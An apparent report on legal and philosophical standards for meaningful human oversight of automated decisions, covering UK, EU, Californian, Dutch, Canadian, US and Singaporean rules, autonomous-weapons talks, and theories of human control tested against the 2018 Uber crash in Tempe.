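The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as scoring job applicants. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases qualify, so a future government could declare a ten-second review sufficient or insufficient.

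The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" them. The recruiter's link to each CV would satisfy that test even if the recruiter never clicked on it. Parliament evidently knew how to require only that a human be able to decide, but it required more than that of employers.

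The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An employer may now automate most hiring decisions if it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are still subject to stricter conditions.

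The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, interpreted the phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have suitable training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
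- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the employer applies it. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because that happens long before anyone applies. Spot checks aren't enough either, because they miss some applicants. Reading 100 randomly chosen low-ranked applications could help the retailer meet its duty to monitor the tool under Article 26 of the AI Act, but in the ICO's view, the other 1,800 rejections would still be automated.

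The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is meant to inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO consulted on the draft, but its *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still called the guidance "forthcoming".

The ICO's work with employers shows why it insists on meaningful human involvement in every decision. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their hiring tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that many rejections were automated in practice. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped those rejections. In another example, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement, a recruiter goes through every candidate's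 score and answers, can also consult the CVs, and then decides.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says these findings came from voluntary engagement, not an audit, so they don't show how common the problem is. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

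EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects that the ICO's approach leaves a loophole, because a person could press a button while the system made all the meaningful decisions. Legally, the criteria largely close this loophole, since pressing a button satisfies almost none of them. The objection is stronger in practice, because the employer is the first to judge whether its own review is meaningful, and an applicant wrongly told that "a recruiter decided" may never learn that there was anything to contest.

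### California and the Netherlands

California approved its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the relevant part from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant matters, including hiring. They do not apply to a business if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on that basis.

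An earlier draft of California's rules also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The regulator removed that test, which was close to the one in SCHUFA. The final rules would therefore not cover a recruiter who studies each file carefully but gives the score great weight, although that recruiter's decisions could still count as automated under SCHUFA.

The AP, which fined Uber, consulted in March 2025 on practical guidance about human intervention. The guidance covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. It covers working conditions more fully than the other three tests compared here. A reviewer with full authority may still not use it when under time pressure or when the screen steers them towards the system's answer.

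| | EU guidelines of 2018 | ICO draft guidance | California rules | Dutch guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Authority and discretion to change it | Authority to make or change it | Authority to depart from the output |
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Ability to interpret and use the output | Understanding of the system and its limits |
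| Information to consider | All the relevant data | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | All relevant factors, including ones the system omits |
| Timing | The company should record the stage | Before each decision takes effect | Implied: the reviewer must make or change the decision | While the reviewer can still affect the outcome |
| Time per case | Not mentioned | Not a separate criterion | Not mentioned | Enough for a real assessment |
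| If the review falls short | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed, with safeguards | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out unless an exception applies | As under the EU guidelines |

Only California's criteria are binding rules in themselves. The others interpret binding law, and a court could read that law differently.

### Applying the tests to the ten-second recruiter

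The recruiter meets several of these criteria. The 16 changed outcomes show some real authority, and the review happens before any rejection goes out. The retailer could also provide training in how the tool works.

The retailer would probably fail all four tests because the recruiter considers too little information. The recruiter spends ten seconds on each applicant, while reading a CV takes about three minutes. In ten seconds, a person can take in a score, a recommendation and perhaps the applicant's last job. That isn't all the relevant data, and it is hardly an analysis of the output together with other information. The SCHUFA reasoning leads to the same result, because the outcome matched the recommendation for 1,984 of 2,000 applicants and the recruiter had little other information.

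Ten seconds can still be enough if the job requires a forklift licence and the screen correctly shows that an applicant has none, or if the recruiter has already read the CVs and is only recording a conclusion. The ICO also doesn't treat every automatic filter as a decision by the system. When a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software applies that list, a person made the decision in advance. A licence requirement is much the same, whereas a prediction of who will be a good employee is an assessment made by the system.

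Even if the recruiter took longer, the result might still not count as a human decision. If a director demands a written defence of every changed ranking but never questions an accepted one, the recruiter will find it hard to use their authority to change rankings. The result can also differ between applicants in the same hiring round. If the recruiter spent three minutes on each of the top 100 applicants and ten seconds on each of the rest, the top 100 would have received a human decision, while most of the others would have received an automated one.

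The best evidence would therefore be a record of which files the recruiter opened and for how long, what else the recruiter knew, and why some outcomes changed. A log of 2,000 clicks proves only that someone was present, and after the Amsterdam appeal ruling, a retailer with no other evidence would probably lose.

### What a low override rate proves

The recruiter changed 16 outcomes in 2,000, an override rate of 0.8%. This may look like proof of a rubber stamp, but the same figure can come from two very different situations:

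- The tool makes 20 wrong recommendations. The recruiter corrects 16 of them and misses 4.
- The tool makes 320 wrong recommendations. The recruiter corrects 16 of them and misses 304.

In the first case, a careful reviewer is checking a good tool, while in the second, the review is almost useless. The override rate doesn't show which is happening, because it depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how often the recruiter notices.

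High agreement is also less informative than it looks when most applicants must be rejected. The tool recommends 100 of 2,000 applicants. A recruiter who ignored it and picked 100 at random would still agree with it on about 90% of applicants, because both reject nearly everyone.

Regulators have generally treated a reviewer's routine agreement with a system as a warning sign, not proof, that decisions are solely automated. In a 2019 blog post, the ICO advised companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, because their decisions may count as solely automated, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). On this view, the decisions of a reviewer who always agrees still count as human if the reviewer can show real work on each file. The CJEU gave agreement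 more weight in SCHUFA, where the near-certainty of refusal after a poor score supported the finding that lenders relied heavily on the score. But reliance means that the score influenced the decision, so agreement alone doesn't show reliance if, for example, a recruiter would have rejected the same people without seeing any scores.

The retailer could test how much the scores influence the recruiter by hiding them for 200 applications close to the cut-off, where the choices are hardest. If the recruiter agrees with the tool on 98% of comparable files when the scores are visible and on 95% when they are hidden, the scores have little influence. If agreement falls to 70% when they are hidden, the scores probably determine the outcome in many cases. The retailer could also plant errors, as in the X-ray test, to see whether the recruiter notices them. If 20 recommendations were deliberately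 wrong, the careful recruiter in the first situation would correct about 16 of them, and the recruiter in the other situation would correct only one.

Hennis, who writes for a training company, suggests that reviewers should override the system often enough to prove that they can. This is sensible for a poor tool but risky as a general rule. If the retailer set a target of overriding 5% of recommendations, its recruiter would have to change 100 outcomes. Only 20 recommendations are wrong, so at least 80 of those changes would make the result worse.

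### When the decision was automated after all

If the recruiter's review doesn't count, the retailer can keep the process in the UK if it adds the safeguards, but in the EU it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely the one for decisions necessary for a contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated first sift. The retailer has 2,000, which its staff could read in 100 hours for about €3,000, so it would struggle to argue that automation is necessary.

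The European Commission proposed changing this in November 2025, in the separate data protection part of the Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The retailer would no longer lose merely because its recruiters could read the applications. Companies can reasonably argue that a person could, at some cost, make almost any decision, so a strict reading leaves the exception with little use. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, replies that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

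The first draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have removed the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the package's data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and any part of the text can still change in the negotiations that follow. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies to the retailer's rejections.

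## Official rules that fix the amount of human control in advance

The tests that the retailer's ten-second recruiter would probably fail depend on what the reviewer actually did, so an employer may learn only from a court or regulator whether its review was enough. Some authorities try to remove this uncertainty by setting a level of human control in advance for each category of AI use. The AI Act does this for one narrow use by requiring two people to check biometric matches. Canada's federal government does it for administrative decisions in general.

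### Canada's questionnaire and four levels

New federal systems have had to comply with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since April 2020. It covers decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision with a system's help.

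A department works out how much human control it needs with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a compulsory questionnaire:

1. It answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by effects on people and the environment (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).
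2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of these, it deducts 15% from its risk score.
3. It divides the result by the maximum risk score. The percentage determines the system's level.
4. It applies the directive's requirements for that level and publishes the assessment.

The requirements in this table come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
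|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

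At Levels III and IV, people must also intervene at specific points before the final decision. This limits flexibility mainly because a department can't argue that its Level III system is accurate enough to run alone. But the 2023 text doesn't specify how closely a person must review each case, so an officer who spent ten seconds confirming each refusal would arguably comply.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to fill part of this gap. At the two upper levels, people would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At the lower levels, they would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its summary, *Progress on AI in government*, lists greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing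 and monitoring among the improvements.

### Scoring a benefits system

Canada's Employment Insurance programme pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives, such as a corrected record from an employer, an officer may have to recalculate a claim. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model on old claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can close the files where the model predicts no change, so that officers can concentrate on the rest.

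Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department scored the model.

| Part of the questionnaire | Answers that earned points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Without the system, the service would not be timely or efficient | 2 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Effects | Partial automation (2), reversible (1), brief (1), and little or no impact in each of five areas, including rights and finances (5) | 9 |
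| Data | Personal information (4), several sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), use in decisions about the same people (2), and the data's origin, control and security class (4) | 18 |
| Total | | 30 |

An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, just inside Level I. The department earned 29 of 46 points for safeguards, or 63%, which was too low for a deduction. With 33 risk points, the model would have been in Level II, and the department would have had to notify claimants and get a review from at least one qualified expert. A person would have had to make the final decision only if the model had scored at least 65 points.

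Several of the answers are debatable. The department answered that claimants are not particularly vulnerable, though they have lost their jobs, and that the system has little effect on their finances. It called the automation "partial" because the system supports an officer. That description fits the files that officers examine better than the ones the programme closes.

The department supported its answer on finances by reporting that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the files it marks "no change" are unchanged. In that case, if the programme closed 100,000 files, it would be wrong about 10,000 of them, and some of those people would be owed money. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of all the unchanged files, in which case we could not tell from it how many underpaid people the model misses. The department describes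 the worst case as a person who is owed a higher benefit but whose file the model marks "no change".

Agents check a random sample of the "no change" files, and an officer does the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file. The second safeguard depends on people knowing there is something to ask about, but Level I didn't require notice. Under the 2024 proposal, departments would have to give notice at every level.

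### What a total score can hide

Adding the points together can hide a grave effect in one area. On the current scale, a system that scored the maximum 52 points for effects and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is Level II. Severity alone can therefore never trigger the requirement for a human decision, although a real system would almost always score points for its data too.

Good safeguards can remove the requirement for a person to decide. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which triggers the requirement. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards such as audit trails and consultations, the score falls to 48%, and the system may decide alone. Rewarding good safeguards is reasonable, but an audit trail mostly helps someone find a wrong refusal afterwards, whereas an officer might have prevented it.

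The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This rewards them for not finding out. A more cautious rule would give unknown answers the highest score until someone has investigated.

The levels also apply to a whole system, although the worst harm may come from only one kind of outcome. Veterans Affairs Canada instead varies the requirement by outcome for a tool that summarises applications for disability benefits. A decision maker may approve an application based on the AI summary, but must read the entire file before refusing one. This directs human review to the cases where a mistake would hurt a veteran. In Employment Insurance, officers mostly don't open files with a "no change" outcome, although that is the outcome that harms an underpaid claimant.

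### The US memorandum on high-impact uses

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets one threshold instead of four levels. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as someone's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, federal hiring, and decisions on benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

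The Canadian recalculation model would probably fall in the benefits category if a US federal agency used it, so a system at Canada's lowest level could be subject to all the US requirements. OMB also recognises the danger, largely omitted from the Canadian score, that an AI system may "silently" decline to take an action without anyone noticing that a decision took place.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses: testing the system before using it, writing an impact assessment, monitoring performance, training operators, providing human oversight, offering appeals and collecting feedback. OMB fixes in advance which uses need human oversight, but it requires only that the oversight be "suitable for high-impact use cases", so each agency decides how much to provide. Affected people should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

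OMB did not require a person to approve every action because some actions cannot wait. For example, an AI system that detects a gas leak may have to close a valve before an official could respond. The agency using such a system must still determine who oversees it and who is accountable for it.

Agencies can be excused from the minimum practices in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. Both exceptions add flexibility, but they also let the official responsible for promoting AI in an agency relax the safeguards on it.

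### Singapore's grid and its rules for AI agents

Singapore's data protection and media authorities last revised the *Model AI Governance Framework* in 2020. It is voluntary and aimed mainly at companies. A company places a use of AI on a grid with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. It then chooses whether to keep a human in the loop, "over" the loop (Singapore's term for "on" the loop) or out of it. In one of the framework's examples, nobody needs to check an online shop's product recommendations, because a bad one does little harm.

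The grid has four boxes, but it sets no numbers and doesn't require a particular type of control for each box. Companies should also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether involving a person is feasible. This makes the grid easy to adapt, but two careful companies can reach different answers. The retailer might call a wrong rejection mild because applicants can apply elsewhere, while an applicant who has been unemployed for a year would call it severe.

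In January 2026, Singapore added a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Classifying a whole use works badly for agents, because the same agent may take a harmless step, such as reading a file, and then pay out €5,000. The framework therefore recommends that organisations limit what an agent can reach and set checkpoints where a person must approve the next step, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data.

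Choosing how many checkpoints to set is difficult. Suppose an officer oversees an AI agent that handles benefits. If only payments above €1,000 need approval, the officer may get ten requests a day and can study each one. If every email needs approval, the officer may get 600 a day and will soon approve them without reading them. The framework recognises automation bias and recommends training people and checking whether their oversight still works, but it doesn't set a maximum number of requests.

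### Draft Annex 22 for medicine manufacturing

The European Commission's draft Annex 22, published for consultation in July 2025, would add rules on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. It bases the required control on both the type of model and its use. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, manufacturers may use only static models that always give the same output for the same input. They should not use generative AI or models that keep learning during use. They may use these for non-critical tasks, but a qualified person must make sure the output is suitable.

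For example, a factory could use a fixed image-recognition model to reject vials that contain particles if it had shown that the model performs at least as well as the inspection it replaces. It couldn't use a large language model for the same job, even if an inspector confirmed every result. This is the least flexible of the schemes. Even if a manufacturer had evidence that a language model detected more contaminated vials, it would have to use something else. The Federal Constitutional Court raised this objection to rigid rules in *Kalkar*.

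Draft Annex 22 allows manufacturers to replace some testing with human review, whereas the AI Act treats oversight as an addition to the provider's other duties. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the decision, it must keep records and monitor the operator's performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output. The draft's approach is defensible only if the manufacturer actually measures the operator's performance, because otherwise neither the model nor the operator has been adequately tested.

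### Evidence that agencies comply

Outsiders can check part of Canada's scheme. Anyone can add up the 30 points for the Employment Insurance model and dispute them. It is harder to tell whether departments assess every system they should. In November 2025, the Government of Canada published an early version of a register of its AI systems. It compiled the register from published impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The assessments evidently didn't cover all of the government's AI systems, though many AI systems make no decisions about people and don't need an assessment.

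A published assessment also proves only that somebody completed the questionnaire. It doesn't show that officers at Levels III and IV make real decisions.

The US evidence is less encouraging. The OMB memorandum gave major agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board and a year, until April 2026, to document the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, found that the agency still needed a board and better classification of its high-impact uses. The classification problem is more serious, because an agency won't apply the oversight requirement to a use it doesn't recognise as high-impact.

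In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) found uneven preparation at other agencies too. The Department of Homeland Security had its own method for identifying high-risk systems, while a small agency that supervises offenders was still developing its procedures. That agency and the Department of Labor expected to need no waivers. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any, but their deadline for public reporting had not yet passed.

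Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI rules. These figures predate M-25-21, so they are evidence of agencies' past habits but not of their response to the current memorandum.

### Three phrases for human control of weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Many would agree with UNESCO that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI, but they disagree about what counts as ceding one.

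Suppose a commander launches a drone that searches 20 square kilometres for up to two hours and destroys any tank it recognises. The commander chose the place, the time and the kind of target, but nobody looks at an individual tank before the drone strikes it. Has a human decided to attack that tank?

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own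 targets.

The directive controls such weapons mainly through procedure. The department must test them realistically, train their operators and design understandable controls. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The department can also waive the review for urgent military need.

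Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised a different phrase, "meaningful human control", in 2013. Supporters of the idea generally want the commander to understand how the weapon will behave, know enough about the place where it will operate, and be able to limit or stop it. The commander in the example might judge the situation well at launch but would still lack meaningful control if refugees arrived an hour later and the drone couldn't be recalled. States have never agreed on a definition, so one government can consider a recall button essential while another considers a time limit enough.

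Drafts in the UN talks combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Requiring "control" goes further than the US directive, but "context-appropriate" brings back the flexibility of "appropriate", much as in the OECD's clause.

### Open wording or fixed limits

The United States has argued for open wording because military situations differ so much. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, so a rule that a person must approve each shot could cost them their lives. Fixed limits on time can also miss what makes a weapon dangerous. Imagine that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank:

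- In a town, it searches for 30 minutes and sees 100 civilian vehicles. The chance of at least one wrong strike is about 10%.
- In a desert, it searches for five hours and sees 10 civilian vehicles. The chance is about 1%.

A one-hour limit would allow the more dangerous mission and forbid the safer one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want firmer limits. In its 2021 position, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of operation, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians.

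Their strongest argument is that open wording can excuse almost anything. A commander who releases 500 drones over a region for a week can say that the level of judgment was appropriate to the context, and an investigator would struggle to prove otherwise. If the commander had to set a limit of 20 square kilometres and two hours, the investigator could check the drones' logs against it. Time also matters because a commander's information goes out of date, and a road that was empty at launch may be full of ambulances by the afternoon.

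The two sides are fairly close on limits of time and area. The ICRC didn't propose a universal number of hours or square kilometres, so a commander could still set tighter limits in a town than in a desert. The open wording could also require commanders to record such limits for each mission. The two sides mainly disagree about rules that would apply in every context, above all a ban on targeting people, and about whether a treaty should bind states to any of these limits or rules.

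Russia has long maintained that the existing laws of war are enough. China has supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that a weapon someone can switch off would probably not count. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but a state can want a treaty without accepting every limit the campaign proposes.

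Open wording also relies on a military to supervise itself well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the official who oversees responsible AI in the Defense Department faced problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended defining who does what in the department's forum on responsible AI and how often it meets. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and its January strategy prioritised speed. These findings cover far more than weapons, but they make it harder to trust the department's own judgment of what is "appropriate".

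### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the text under consideration there as a possible basis for a future instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

The UN arms conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it should contain or whether it will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes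 the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

Supporters of a treaty strongly criticized the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said militaries are already using this technology on the battlefield and that delay puts civilians at risk.

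The decision goes slightly further than the previous mandate, under which experts were to formulate only "elements" of an instrument. But any state that opposes fixed limits can still block them, so the most likely result is either open-ended wording or no agreement.

### What the United States and China said that month

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

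China's account of the talks included a broader commitment by the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The commitment doesn't specifically mention military decisions. Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

"Involved" is a weak requirement, even though Bessent's "always" sounds stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09. Both the commander who launched the tank-hunting drone and the engineer who programmed it were involved in its attacks. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to a stricter reading.

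The two countries have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. That commitment is not a treaty either, but it reserves a particular decision for humans in every context. For conventional weapons, the United States has its own directive, which it can change on its own, and the UN conference has promised in writing to keep working on an instrument.

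## Theories of sufficient human control, with a worked calculation

Rules that require "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control, or require humans to be "involved", give a recruiter or a commander little guidance unless somebody explains what makes control good enough. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether a person must be present, what that person must know and be able to do, and what the control is for.

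We can compare these theories by asking whether the car in a fatal road accident was under sufficient human control. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and an operator sat in the driver's seat, according to the US accident investigator's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB). Smart Cities Dive reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers. It kept changing its classification of her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber had cut back to one operator per car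 less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019).

### Control without a person in the loop

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a person's presence is not enough, and control doesn't always require it. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but controls very little. The two philosophers adapt a theory of moral responsibility under which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it can respond to reasons and is their own. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

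- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. In one example, an image classifier reliably separated wolves from huskies, but only because most wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

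Uber's car failed the tracking condition in a similar way. People have the same reason not to hit a pedestrian wherever she crosses, but the software's response depended on whether she was on a crosswalk. The tracing condition is harder to judge. The operator presumably knew that others would blame her for an accident, but she may not have known how the software handled jaywalkers. Uber's engineers could have known that, but they may have thought the operator was responsible for catching what the software missed. If nobody was in a position to understand both the software's behavior and their own responsibility for it, there was a responsibility gap. But a senior engineer probably was in that position, which would satisfy the tracing condition even though the test unit had no formal safety plan.

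On this account, a commander could have meaningful control over a tank-hunting drone without approving each strike, if the drone reliably followed the commander's reasons. Engineers can also improve control by changing a system's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane with no pedestrians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how reliably a system must follow human reasons, because that depends on the context. They also separate control from good conduct, so a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control over it.

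### Four conditions for the overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the overseer. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | The operator in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real way to change the system or its effects | She could brake and steer |
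| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what to do about it | She could have watched the road, but the software recognised the emergency too late to be much help |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Doubtful, if the job was too monotonous for a normal person |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risks | Doubtful, since she was watching a video |

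The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The last two rows therefore help decide whom to blame. If monotony had deprived the operator of self-control, she would not have been morally responsible, and Uber would have created a job that nobody could do well. If she could have paid attention but preferred the video, she was responsible and had the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to share responsibility, so blaming her would not excuse the managers who removed the second operator.

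Article 14 of the AI Act lists abilities for overseers that cover the first three conditions in some form, but it includes little about intentions. Intentions can fail in an office too. If a manager has to correct unfair rankings and also invite only the strongest candidates, the second duty may discourage the manager from carrying out the first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

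Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it a given context requires.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers should first decide what purpose the human is meant to serve. They criticise adding a human to compensate for a machine's weaknesses, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining humans and machines creates new problems, such as a machine handing over control when the person has only one second to react.

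"Humans in the Loop" identifies nine roles for a person working with an automated system. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry responsibility. The person may also show that somebody has done something about the risk, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system with its users.

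The operator in Tempe was supposed to fill the first two roles and failed at both. But she gave the authorities somebody to hold responsible, and her presence may have reassured the public that Uber was supervising its tests. The same person can therefore be sufficient for one role and useless for another. Some roles don't require better decisions. For example, a regulator could make people approve high-frequency trades one by one just to slow trading down.

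Lawmakers most often expect human reviewers to correct errors, but a benefits system in Michigan shows why having a reviewer is little evidence that errors get corrected. The system accused people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person took part and 44% were wrong when somebody reviewed them. If the two groups of cases were comparable, review helped a great deal, but an agency still can't defend a process in which nearly half of the reviewed accusations are false.

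### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise human discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that all three share two flaws.

The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight asked of them, which Green concludes from experiments and field studies. One might expect this, since agencies often buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own.

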